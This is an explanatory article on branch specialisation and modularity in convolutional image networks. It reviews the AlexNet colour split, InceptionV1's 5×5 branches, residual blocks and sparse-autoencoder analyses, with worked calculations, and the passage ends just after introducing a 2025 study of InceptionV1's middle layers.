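# Branch specialisation and modularity in convolutional networks

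## Filters, branches and what counts as specialisation

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to recognise images from examples. It passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new set of maps from the maps below it. The network's pattern detectors are called units. In the simplest designs, the layers form a single chain. Other designs split some layers into parallel branches, which compute separately until the network joins their outputs. Branch specialisation is the tendency of units with related functions to gather in the same branch during training, although nothing in the design assigns them there.

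The term "branch specialisation" comes from a 2021 paper of that name by Voss and colleagues. The earliest case they knew of was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the early layers between two graphics cards and found mostly colourless edge filters on one card and mostly colour filters on the other. Much research on the insides of neural networks examines one unit at a time. Voss and colleagues wanted to know whether networks also have larger parts, comparable to the organs of a body, that could each be studied separately. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary networks divide up this way, and much of the disagreement is about what people mean by a part and its job.

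### From an image to a unit

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, or channels, which hold the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolutional filter has one small grid of weights, a kernel, for each channel. At a given position the layer multiplies the pixels under each kernel by the kernel's weights, adds up the products over all three channels, and adds a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter along and repeats the sum. PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the reference page for the convolutional layer in a widely used software library, gives the rule for any number of input channels:

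output map = bias + the sum, over all input channels, of (kernel for that channel ⋆ that channel)

The star stands for the sliding multiplication, which uses the same weights at every position. Most networks then apply a nonlinearity to the result, commonly the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, describe a convolutional network in their slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) as one localised linear filter applied all over the input. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 × 11 pixels in three channels, so it has 363 weights, and it produces a map of 55 × 55 responses.

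A unit is one such filter together with its map, and a layer is a set of units that take the same kind of input. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* notes that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, while others call the filter itself a neuron.

Whether a first-layer unit responds to colour depends on how its red, green and blue kernels compare. If all three equal the same kernel k, the response is k⋆R + k⋆G + k⋆B = k⋆(R + G + B), so the unit responds to brightness alone. If instead the red kernel is k, the green kernel is −k and the blue kernel is zero, the response is k⋆(R − G), which is zero everywhere on a grey image because red and green are equal there. Most learned filters fall between these two cases.

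A researcher can also make the same comparison by eye. A first-layer filter has one weight for each of the three colours at each pixel, so its weights can be rescaled and displayed as a small colour picture. The brightness filter appears grey, and the red-green filter appears in reds and greens. This doesn't work for the second layer. If the first layer has 96 units, an ordinary second-layer filter has 96 kernels, one for each unit, and a colour picture has only three channels. Even a plot of a single kernel means little to someone who does not already know what the corresponding first-layer unit detects. Kernels become harder to interpret with depth because, as Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes, a network builds textures out of edges, patterns out of textures and parts of objects out of patterns.

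Feature visualisation gets round the problem by working backwards from the response. The method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts with an image of random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter a chosen unit's response, adjusts the pixels to raise that response, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognisable. Researchers may therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image slightly before every step so that only robust patterns survive, or search only among images that a separate model of natural pictures can generate. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell how much of it came from the unit.

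An optimised image contains what drives a unit's response, without the things that merely tend to appear alongside it in photographs that excite the unit, but it can still mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 network also known as InceptionV1, plain optimisation produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture.

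Another GoogLeNet unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a colour contrast. Polysemantic units make it hard to say what a branch does, because a tally of features by branch must either leave them out or count them more than once. In the same essay, a circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together compute something. In one circuit, early curve units feed later, more elaborate curve units. The weights from an early unit to a later one in the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid in which the positive values trace a curve.

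### Branches, groups and the sum at the join

A branch is a sequence of layers that receives no input from parallel layers until the network joins their outputs. Branches are usually built with grouped convolutions. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016) defines a grouped convolution as a layer that divides its input and output channels into groups and convolves each group separately. According to the PyTorch documentation, a layer with two groups is equivalent to two smaller layers side by side, each taking half the input channels and producing half the output channels.

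In a small network with eight units per layer and 3 × 3 kernels, an ordinary second-layer unit takes input from all eight first-layer units, so it has 8 × 9 = 72 weights and the layer has 576. If the layer is split into two groups, each unit takes input from only four first-layer units, so it has 36 weights and the layer has 288. The eight biases are unchanged. The 288 removed weights are the ones that would have connected each half of the first layer to the opposite half of the second.

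Both halves of the first layer receive the whole image, so the layer has the same 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 weights whether or not it is divided into branches. If the second layer then took input from all eight units, the division would have no effect. Xie and colleagues make the equivalent observation about their own blocks, noting that a branched block only two layers deep is just a wide ordinary one. So when first-layer filters group by branch, the division matters because the second layer lacks connections across branches.

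Branching makes a unit's position meaningful. In an ordinary layer, the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so a given feature is equally likely to appear in any position. In a branched network, moving a unit to another branch changes which later units receive its output.

AlexNet's designers used groups to spread the network over two graphics cards, which Xie and colleagues call an "engineering compromise". Their own network, ResNeXt, uses groups to save weights so that the middle layer of each block can be wider. A standard block in the network they started from has about 70,000 weights and a middle layer 64 units wide. A version with 32 narrow branches has about as many weights, but its middle layer is 128 units wide. In a 50-layer network, the change cut the error rate on ImageNet, the standard image-classification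 test of the time, from 23.9% to 22.2%. This improvement doesn't show what the individual branches learned.

At the join, the network stacks the branches' maps and hands them all to the next layer. Call the eight second-layer maps h₁ to h₈, the first four from branch A and the rest from branch B. Before the nonlinearity, a third-layer unit computes

z = b + (w₁⋆h₁ + … + w₄⋆h₄) + (w₅⋆h₅ + … + w₈⋆h₈)

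where b is its bias and each w is a kernel. The first bracket depends only on branch A and the second only on branch B. Stacking the maps and then convolving thus gives the same result as convolving each branch's maps separately and adding the two answers. Xie and colleagues write the identity in matrix form, A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ = [A₁, A₂][B₁; B₂], where each B is a branch's output and each A is the set of weights that reads it. Max-pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping the largest response in each neighbourhood, treats every map on its own, so a pooling step before the join leaves the sum intact.

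The separation ends at the nonlinearity. Suppose branch A contributes 3 at some position, branch B contributes −2 and the bias is zero. The unit's output after the ReLU is 1. Switching off branch B raises it to 3, and switching off branch A lowers it to 0. Switching off chosen units or branches to find out what the network can no longer do is called a lesion, by analogy with brain damage. A lesion to one branch removes exactly that branch's contribution from every such sum, but as the example shows, the effects of two separate lesions need not add up to the effect of making both at once.

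### Structure without function, and function without structure

People use the word "modular" for two different properties, structural modularity and functional specialisation, and a network can have either one without the other. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses the structural sense, in which a network can be partitioned into modules with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system functionally specialised to the extent that a given function consistently uses only part of it, and "modular" if the specialisation is very pronounced.

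Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network with a lot of structural modularity and very little functional specialisation. It had two halves of 100 units each, densely connected inside, with an adjustable number of connections between them. The network was recurrent, meaning that it fed its own activity back in over several time steps, and it had no convolutions. Each half received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half only needed to tell the other whether its digit was odd or even, which takes one bit, so each could have recognised only its own digit.

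An earlier version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) measured the wiring with Q, a standard score that compares the share of connections inside the groups with the share expected from random rewiring. For two equal groups, Q runs from 0 to 0.5. At Q = 0.35, where roughly 18% of the possible connections between the halves were present, all three measures of specialisation found little or none. On two of the three, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when about 100 or fewer of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. The 2025 version still concludes that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation.

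This was an easy case for specialisation, since each half had its own digit to process. AlexNet's early branches have no connections between them, which puts them at the extreme end of Béna and Goodman's scale. But both branches receive the same image, and nothing in the input assigns colour to either branch.

Units can also specialise without their connections forming groups. Suppose half the units in a layer respond only to colour and half only to edges, and every unit in the next layer reads all of them with weights of similar size. The functions are separate, but the weights contain no groups. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found something close to this in trained networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, they trained recurrent networks with no built-in modules on 11 small cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that share no computational requirements.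 One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. When the units used softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, 74% of them specialised in one task or the other, judging by how much their activity varied during each. Saha and colleagues did not measure whether the learned weights had also formed groups, so the units specialised without designed structure, but training may have produced some.

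They also tested the division with lesions. They looked for a double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damaging one set of units impairs the first task and spares the second, while damaging another set does the reverse. This is stronger evidence than unit activity alone, because a unit can be active during a task that does not need it. The softplus networks showed a double dissociation, with a score of 0.59 on an index of how selective the damage was.

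Networks with a different nonlinearity, tanh, scored 0.00. But when Saha and colleagues looked for combinations of units instead of single ones, and switched those off, the score rose to between 0.37 and 0.47. The tanh networks did have separate mechanisms for the two tasks, spread across units that took part in both. This matters less for a built-in branch, which is by definition a set of whole units. In a network without branches, a search that sorts units into groups could find nothing even though the functions are separable.

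AlexNet's designers imposed its structural modularity, while its functional specialisation seemed to appear during training. A split in one trained network might be an accident of its random starting weights, so the first questions are whether the specialisation is real and whether it recurs when someone retrains the network or changes its architecture. If it does recur, the cause could be something in the statistics of photographs that already separates colour from brightness, or something in training that pushes two branches apart whatever the images contain. Another question is whether a similar division exists in networks built without branches.

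## The colour split in AlexNet's first layer

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The network they wanted was too big for one of their graphics cards, which had 3 gigabytes of memory each, so they split the units evenly between two cards. They limited which layers could take input from the other card, to keep the communication between cards to an acceptable fraction of the computation.

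### The wiring, layer by layer

| Layer | Units per card | Size of each filter | Takes input from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 48 | 11 × 11 × 3 | the whole image |
| Convolutional 2 | 128 | 5 × 5 × 48 | its own card |
| Convolutional 3 | 192 | 3 × 3 × 256 | both cards |
| Convolutional 4 | 192 | 3 × 3 × 192 | its own card |
| Convolutional 5 | 128 | 3 × 3 × 192 | its own card |
| Fully connected 1 and 2 | 2,048 | – | both cards |
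| Output | 1,000 in total | – | both cards |

The last number in each filter size is the number of input maps (in the first layer, the number of colour channels). A second-layer filter takes input from only 48 of the 96 first-layer maps, so it has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights instead of 2,400.

When the trained network classifies an image, its two halves first exchange information at the third layer, where every unit takes input from all 256 second-layer maps. The colour split appeared in the pair of branches formed by the first two layers. A second pair runs from the third layer to the fifth. All third-layer units have the same input, as all first-layer units do, but each fourth-layer unit receives only the third-layer maps on its own card.

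### Why the error rates don't settle the matter

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet, which was split across two cards, with a smaller network that fitted on one. AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of test images for which the network's most probable label is wrong, was 1.7 percentage points lower. Its top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among the five most probable, was 1.2 points lower.

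This may not be a benefit of having a colour branch, because the two-card network was also larger, with 96 first-layer filters to the one-card network's 48. The one-card network was still more than half the size of the other. Most of AlexNet's weights are in the first fully connected layer, and their number depends on how many units the last convolutional layer has. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore kept the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers at full size, so that the two networks had a similar total number of weights. They pointed out that this biased the comparison in favour of the one-card network.

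A fairer test of the split would keep all the units and let them connect across the two cards, although that would double the number of weights in the second, fourth and fifth layers. It would still test only the effect of the wiring. To test the effect of specialisation, someone would have to compare networks with identical wiring, some with their colour filters on one card and others with them spread over both.

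### What the designers reported

The original observation is a few sentences and one picture. The picture shows the 96 first-layer filters of a single trained network as small colour patches, with the 48 from the first card above the 48 from the second. Krizhevsky and colleagues described the first card's filters as "largely color-agnostic" and the second card's as largely colour-specific, and attributed the difference to the restricted connections between the cards. They reported that this kind of specialisation "occurs during every run" regardless of the random starting weights, although which card learns which kind of filter can change.

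The renumbering is expected, since the two halves have the same design and nothing favours the second card for colour. The claim is that the colour filters end up together, on either card.

Krizhevsky and colleagues did not publish the number of runs, the filters from any second run, or the number of filters on each card that did not fit the colour split. They gave no measure of colour selectivity, so readers cannot tell how uneven a division had to be to count as a split. They also did not show the filters of the one-card network, which would have helped readers judge whether the same two kinds of filter form when the network is not divided between cards.

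### Scoring a filter's colour selectivity

A simple score compares a filter's red, green and blue kernels. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, computed the correlation between each pair of kernels and took the lowest of the three, r_min. The colour index is then

colour index = 0.5 − 0.5 × r_min

If all three kernels are the same, every correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If two kernels are exact opposites, r_min is −1 and the index is 1.

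Take a tiny filter that covers 2 × 2 pixels, with these weights:

- red: 2, 1, −1, −2
- green: 1, 2, −2, −1
- blue: 1, −2, 2, −1

The weights in each kernel sum to zero and their squares sum to 10, so the correlation between two kernels is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by 10. The correlation is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/10 = 0.8 for red and green, (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/10 = 0 for red and blue, and (1 − 4 − 4 + 1)/10 = −0.6 for green and blue. The lowest correlation is −0.6, so the colour index is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the filter is strongly colour selective.

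Real filters come close to both ends of the scale. In one of Tamura's trained networks, a filter that responded most strongly to red and had no preferred orientation had an index of 0.994, while a colourless filter for slanted edges had one of 0.00102.

The index can miss differences in how strongly a filter responds to each colour, because correlation ignores the size of the weights. If the red kernel is k and the green and blue kernels are both 0.1k, all three correlations are 1 and the index is 0, even though the filter responds ten times as strongly to red as to green or blue.

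Another way to score a filter is to measure the angle between its preferred colour direction and the grey axis, the line along which red, green and blue are equal. An angle of 0° means pure brightness and 90° means pure colour. The filter in the last example has the direction (1, 0.1, 0.1), so the cosine of its angle is 1.2/(√3 × √1.02), or about 0.69. The angle is about 47°, just on the colour side of the midpoint. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same filter, and a count of "colour filters" depends on which method a researcher chose.

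Neither calculation works directly on the weights of deeper layers, whose filters don't have red, green and blue kernels. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, used images instead. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that excited it most, giving more weight to patches that produced stronger responses. They found the main direction in which the colours of the average patch varied, measured its angle to the grey axis in degrees, and divided by 90 to get an index from 0 to 1. A unit that responds to many different colours produces a greyish average and scores low, so the index measures preference for particular colours rather than sensitivity to colour in general.

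Rafegas and colleagues applied the index to VGG-M, an unbranched network that has 96 first-layer filters, like AlexNet. About 40% of the units in the first layer were colour selective, compared with 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers. Converting a sample of ImageNet photographs to greyscale raised the network's top-1 error from 27.5% to 51.1%. Colour filters are therefore common in VGG-M, but the results can't show a split because the network has no branches.

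Other measures give much lower counts. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk subtracted each unit's average response to greyscale images from its average response to the colour originals. They counted a unit as colour sensitive only if this difference exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. By this test, 7.1% of the units in VGG-19, another unbranched network, were colour sensitive, and they reported analogous conclusions for AlexNet. However, if the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 5% of units would pass regardless of how much the layer depended on colour. The threshold is therefore better for identifying the most colour-sensitive units in a layer than for measuring how many there are.

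### Counting the split over many networks

In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner statistically tested the designers' claim that the colour split occurs in "every run". They trained 34 new copies of AlexNet and added one that was already trained, for 35 networks and 3,360 first-layer filters. They measured each filter's preferred direction in a colour space built from the pixel colours of the training images, as Flachot explains in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They counted a filter as a colour filter if it responded more to colour than to brightness, with the boundary at 45°. About half the filters were colour filters.

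In 32 of the 35 networks, the colour filters were more concentrated on one card than chance would explain. The strength of the split varied, but in many networks it was nearly perfect. These results largely support Krizhevsky and colleagues.

A "more than chance" split can be slight or nearly complete. Suppose 48 of the 96 filters are colour filters, and all 96 are assigned at random to two graphics cards, 48 to each. Each card would get 24 colour filters on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A division of 30 and 18 would already be unlikely by chance, but someone looking at the filters might not call it a split. The near-perfect cases are therefore the more informative part of Flachot and Gegenfurtner's result.

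They also found that networks with a stronger split tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. All 35 networks had the same architecture, so this is closer to a test of specialisation than the original comparison between one card and two. But accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across the networks, and the correlation doesn't show that the split caused the difference, because a training run that went well for some other reason might have produced both the stronger split and the higher accuracy.

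Tamura, by contrast, found a correlation of only 0.026 between the strength of the colour split and top-5 accuracy. He trained 16 networks based on AlexNet, with two branches that stayed separate through all five convolutional layers. He varied the learning rate and the number of images per training step in some of the networks, which could have hidden a small effect. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that the colour split makes AlexNet much better at classifying images.

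The split was also less regular in Tamura's networks. The colour index differed significantly between the branches in 12 of the 16. In eight networks, one branch had filters that were more colourful, less selective for orientation and tuned to coarser patterns, while the other had colourless filters for finely spaced edges. Networks trained on fewer images per step tended to have a stronger split, but networks trained with the same settings still varied a lot.

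The 75% proportion is lower than Flachot and Gegenfurtner's 91%, but the difference may not be meaningful because the samples are small and the two studies used different architectures and tests. Both results suggest that a clean split does not happen every time.

Tamura also built other branched networks, one of each kind. The table gives the median colour index of the first-layer filters in each branch, and includes two of the AlexNet-based networks for comparison.

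| Network | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-based, clear split | 0.46 | 0.0050 | – |
| AlexNet-based, no significant split | 0.0068 | 0.019 | – |
| VGG11-based | 0.00082 | 0.022 | – |
| ResNet26-based | 0.027 | 0.43 | – |
| AlexNet-based, three branches | 0.018 | 0.66 | 0.0021 |

The ResNet26 version has a clear colour branch. The split in the VGG11 version is less convincing. The difference between its branches is statistically significant, but a typical filter in either branch is almost colourless, and the index for the more colourful branch is about the same as in the AlexNet-based network without a significant split.

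### The 2021 replications

Three years before Tamura's study, Voss and colleagues made broader claims in *Branch Specialization*. They write that the colour split appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained, that it also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and that it persists when the training images come from Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

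They give no count of networks, colour index or rate of exceptions. For retrained AlexNets, Flachot and Gegenfurtner's 32 out of 35 is better evidence, and for other architectures Tamura at least gives measurements, though only of single networks. Neither study supports the claim about Places, because both trained their networks on ImageNet. If that claim holds, the split doesn't depend on ImageNet's particular categories, such as its many breeds of dog. But Places and ImageNet both consist of ordinary photographs, so the result would not show whether the split comes from the colours in photographs or from how branches compete during training.

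Voss and colleagues used feature visualisation to produce an image for each unit in AlexNet's second layer. The images from the two branches differ in colour much as the first-layer filters do. This extends the description of the branches, but it isn't independent evidence that units group by function. A second-layer unit takes input only from its own branch, so if every first-layer filter there responds only to brightness, the second-layer unit must too.

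Voss and colleagues also trained a small network on ImageNet with its first layer split into four branches and its remaining layers modelled roughly on GoogLeNet. They had analysed the weights between GoogLeNet's first two convolutional layers, which are not split into branches, and the results suggested that first-layer filters differ mainly in colour and then in spatial frequency, which is how finely spaced a filter's light and dark bands are. They therefore expected the additional branches to divide the filters by frequency as well. By their description, one branch had high-frequency black-and-white filters, one had mid-frequency filters that were mostly black and white, one had mid-frequency colour filters, and one had low-frequency colour filters. The evidence is again a picture of one network, and they say only that the prediction "seems like it may be true".

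Colour filters tend to have low frequencies. In one of Tamura's networks, the correlation between colour index and preferred frequency was −0.66. The original two-branch split could therefore be a split by frequency that happens to look like one by colour. In the four-branch network, however, the two middle branches have similar frequencies and still differ in colour, which suggests that frequency doesn't fully explain the split.

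Tamura's three-branch network provides numbers for the other half of the prediction. Two of its branches were almost colourless. Their filters preferred different frequencies, averaging 0.90 cycles across the filter in one branch and 2.31 in the other. The colour branch had the lowest average, 0.48.

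## Specialised branches in later layers and other networks

Testing whether branches also specialise beyond the first layer requires working out what hundreds of deeper units respond to. The Circuits project, which began in 2020 in the online journal Distill, did much of this work for InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Distill describes the aim as understanding each of the network's roughly 10,000 units and its connections, one by one. It published the results as short articles and asked readers to treat them as "early stage exploratory research". One of these articles, *Branch Specialization*, gives unit counts for branches in two of InceptionV1's later layers.

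### The four-way block

InceptionV1 begins with ordinary convolutions and continues with nine blocks, which researchers label mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block passes its input through four branches and stacks their outputs. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, give the branches as follows:

- a 1×1 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution, then a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution, then a 5×5 convolution
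- max-pooling, then a 1×1 convolution

A 1×1 filter covers a single position and combines the values of all the input maps there. In the second and third branches it acts as a bottleneck. The mixed3a block receives 192 maps, and its 5×5 branch first reduces them to 16 and then computes 32 output maps. This takes 192 × 16 + 16 × 25 × 32 = 15,872 weights. Without the bottleneck, the 32 5×5 filters would need 192 × 25 × 32 = 153,600 weights.

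The bottleneck also separates the 5×5 branch from the others, because no other branch takes input from those 16 maps. The 1×1 branch has no such separation. It is one layer deep and takes input from every map, so its units differ from those of an ordinary layer only in kernel size.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process an image at several scales at once. They expected some groups of related units to respond to compact regions and others to wider ones, and chose the filter sizes to suit both. They expected some sorting by size among the branches but did not assign particular features to particular branches.

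### Counting units in the 5×5 branches

In mixed3a, Voss and colleagues counted nine units that distinguish black-and-white from coloured regions, all in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next block, mixed3b, they counted 30 curve-related units, including units for circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 units. That branch also has more than its share of units for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which are built from the same parts as curves. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to favour complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but Voss and colleagues had not categorised the whole layer and so gave no count.

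If someone picked nine of the 256 units in mixed3a at random, the chance that all nine would be in the 5×5 branch is

(32 choose 9) / (256 choose 9) = 32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2.5 in a billion. The first fraction is the chance that the first unit is in the branch. If it is, 31 of the remaining 255 units are in the branch, which gives the second fraction, and so on. The same calculation for mixed3b gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues state looser limits of 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰.

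These figures assume someone chose the branch and the category before looking at the units, but Voss and colleagues noticed the pattern while browsing the units of different layers. A rough correction is to suppose they had 36 branches and 50 categories to choose from, or 1,800 combinations. Even if every combination had a 2.5-in-a-billion chance of a perfect match, the chance of finding at least one would be below 5 in a million.

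The labels are harder to correct for. The circuits researchers sorted units by hand and described their categories as ad hoc. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) give an example from mixed4a of how much a label can depend on judgement. Unit 406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

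A few sorting mistakes would not overturn the result for mixed3a. If the researchers had missed two black-and-white-versus-colour units in other branches, the count would be 9 out of 11, and the chance of a result at least that extreme would still be about 1 in 9 million. Bias is a more serious concern than random error. The network stacks its branches in a fixed order, so a unit's number reveals its branch, and someone sorting units in order might be more likely to call a doubtful shape "curve-related" if its neighbours were curves. "Curve-related" is also a broad category, since only ten of the 30 units are the plain curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues studied. A second group could sort the units without seeing their numbers to test how much this bias affects the result.

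### Does the larger kernel explain it?

A very low probability rules out random placement, but it doesn't show that separating the branches caused related units to group together. The 5×5 branch also has the largest kernels in the block, and some features may be easier to compute with a large kernel.

Voss and colleagues raised this problem themselves and answered that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If kernel size were the whole explanation, they argued, the 5×5 branch in mixed3a should contain some curve units and the 5×5 branch in mixed3b some colour units, but they saw neither.

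This is a good argument against the idea that 5×5 kernels always attract the same features, but kernel size could still matter if different features benefit from it in different layers. Nearly all the large weights of the black-and-white detector in mixed3a are negative weights from colour units, so it responds where colour is absent. A large kernel lets it check a wider area. The curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, could also benefit from covering a wider area. Cammarata and colleagues report that mixed3a has curve units as well, so the kernel explanation would have to account for why those units formed in other branches. Perhaps the colour units benefited more from the large kernel, and the 5×5 branch had room for only 32 units.

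The bottleneck could produce the same pattern. All 32 units in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a must be built from the same 16 maps, which is easier if they need similar information. This explanation does depend on the branch being separate, so it is closer to what Voss and colleagues meant.

Voss and colleagues also suggest that specialisation is clearest when a branch is a small part of its layer, and they call the 5×5 branch the smallest. But in the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the pooling branch is the same size as the 5×5 branch in mixed3a (32 units each) and smaller in mixed3b (64 units compared with 96). Voss and colleagues describe no specialisation in the pooling branches, so being small is probably not enough to make a branch specialise.

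Someone could separate these explanations by training versions of InceptionV1 whose branches all have the same kernel size but keep their original numbers of units and their bottlenecks. Voss and colleagues report no such experiment. The two branches in AlexNet's first layer have kernels of the same size, so the colour split doesn't require a difference in kernel size, but this doesn't show how much that difference contributes in InceptionV1.

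### Why AlexNet's later layers are less clear

AlexNet's fourth and fifth convolutional layers are also split between two cards, but Voss and colleagues found the pattern there "very subtle". They describe dozens of small clusters of related units, each mostly on one card, and say it is hard to be sure the clusters are not noise.

Some of the difficulty is arithmetic. Each card has 192 of the 384 units in the fourth layer. A branch that large has to contain half of everything the layer detects, so no single description is likely to fit it. Small clusters also fall on one card by chance quite often. For a group of four related units, the probability is

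2 × (192/384 × 191/383 × 190/382 × 189/381) ≈ 0.12

where the factor of 2 allows for either card. With dozens of such groups, several would look perfectly specialised even if the units were placed at random. Even a group of nine would have about a 1 in 280 chance of falling on one card, compared with 1 in 400 million for the nine colour units in mixed3a.

The subtle pattern is therefore weak evidence either way. AlexNet's later branches may be no less specialised than InceptionV1's, but a researcher would need to count over many groups to show this, preferably using labels from someone who did not know which GPU each unit was on.

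### Residual blocks as parallel branches

Voss and colleagues also extend the idea to residual networks, which usually look like a single chain of blocks. A residual block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. If x₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are the computations in the first two blocks, then

x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

The final result is the sum of the original input and one contribution from each block, much like the sum of two branches where they join. In this sense the blocks run in parallel. Unlike a true branch, however, the second block takes the first block's output as part of its input. The parallel description is most accurate when f₁ changes the input so little that f₂ would produce almost the same output without it.

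Some lesion experiments support this description. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit et al., 2016) treats a residual network as a collection of paths, each of which goes through some blocks and skips the others. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and removing one block leaves half of them, whereas removing a layer from an ordinary chain would cut every path. Veit and colleagues removed blocks at random from a trained network with 54 blocks. The error rose smoothly as they removed more, and was still around 0.2 after they had removed ten, which leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, or about a thousandth of the original number.

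However, this result doesn't show that different blocks do different things. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) describes another interpretation, in which successive blocks make small refinements to the same representation. Removing one block would then do little damage because the others do similar work, which is nearly the opposite of specialisation.

Voss and colleagues say that in very deep networks, such as ResNet-152, residual blocks typically specialise. They suggest that a block's exact depth matters less in these networks, so the blocks behave more like branches. They give no counts or examples. Evidence for this would also need to account for depth, since early blocks may detect simpler features than late ones in any network. It would be more convincing to find that neighbouring blocks have distinct roles, and that these roles sometimes swap after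 retraining, as the colour and edge filters do between AlexNet's GPUs.

### When a feature has no single branch

So far, the evidence for InceptionV1 consists of counts of units. Counting works well if each unit responds to one feature and each feature has its own unit. Polysemantic units break the first condition because they respond to several features. What Olah and colleagues call superposition breaks the second, because the network spreads a feature over many units, presumably to represent more features than it has units. If those units are in different branches, the feature doesn't belong to any single branch, and counting units doesn't show this.

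A sparse autoencoder can find such features. It is a small extra network trained to express a layer's responses as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract interpretable features from a small language model, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to InceptionV1.

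At each position in an image, the 480 units of mixed3b produce 480 numbers, which form a vector x. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, a list of 480 weights for how much each unit contributes, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present. Training reduces the difference between x and its approximation while penalising the features' total strength, so that most strengths are zero at any one position. There are more features than units. In mixed3b, Gorton used eight times as many.

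One of Gorton's examples is a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Voss and colleagues had included such double-curve units among their 30. The autoencoder split the unit mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one for both together. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty, the combined feature weakened and the separate ones strengthened, which suggests that the unit did combine two features.

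Gorton at first assumed that each feature would form in the branch with the most suitable filter size. To save computation, she therefore trained one autoencoder on only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and another on only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. She then trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that features were spread across branches much more than she had expected.

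Gorton measured how much of each feature's direction lay in the 5×5 branch, leaving out negative weights. The results ranged from nearly 0% to about 80%. The features most concentrated there tended to be curve detectors, which agrees with Voss and colleagues, but many other features were probably spread across branches. The concentration is therefore real but less complete than the original count of 30 out of 30 suggested.

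Gorton reported early results for two later blocks, mixed4e and mixed5b. In mixed4e, features were distributed across the branches roughly as in mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of features were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch, and most were more spread out. She did not work out what the concentrated features detected.

### The middle layers of InceptionV1

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the middle layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. He trained each autoencoder on a whole layer, with 16 times as many features as the layer has units. At each position, he kept only the 32 strongest features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising strong features.

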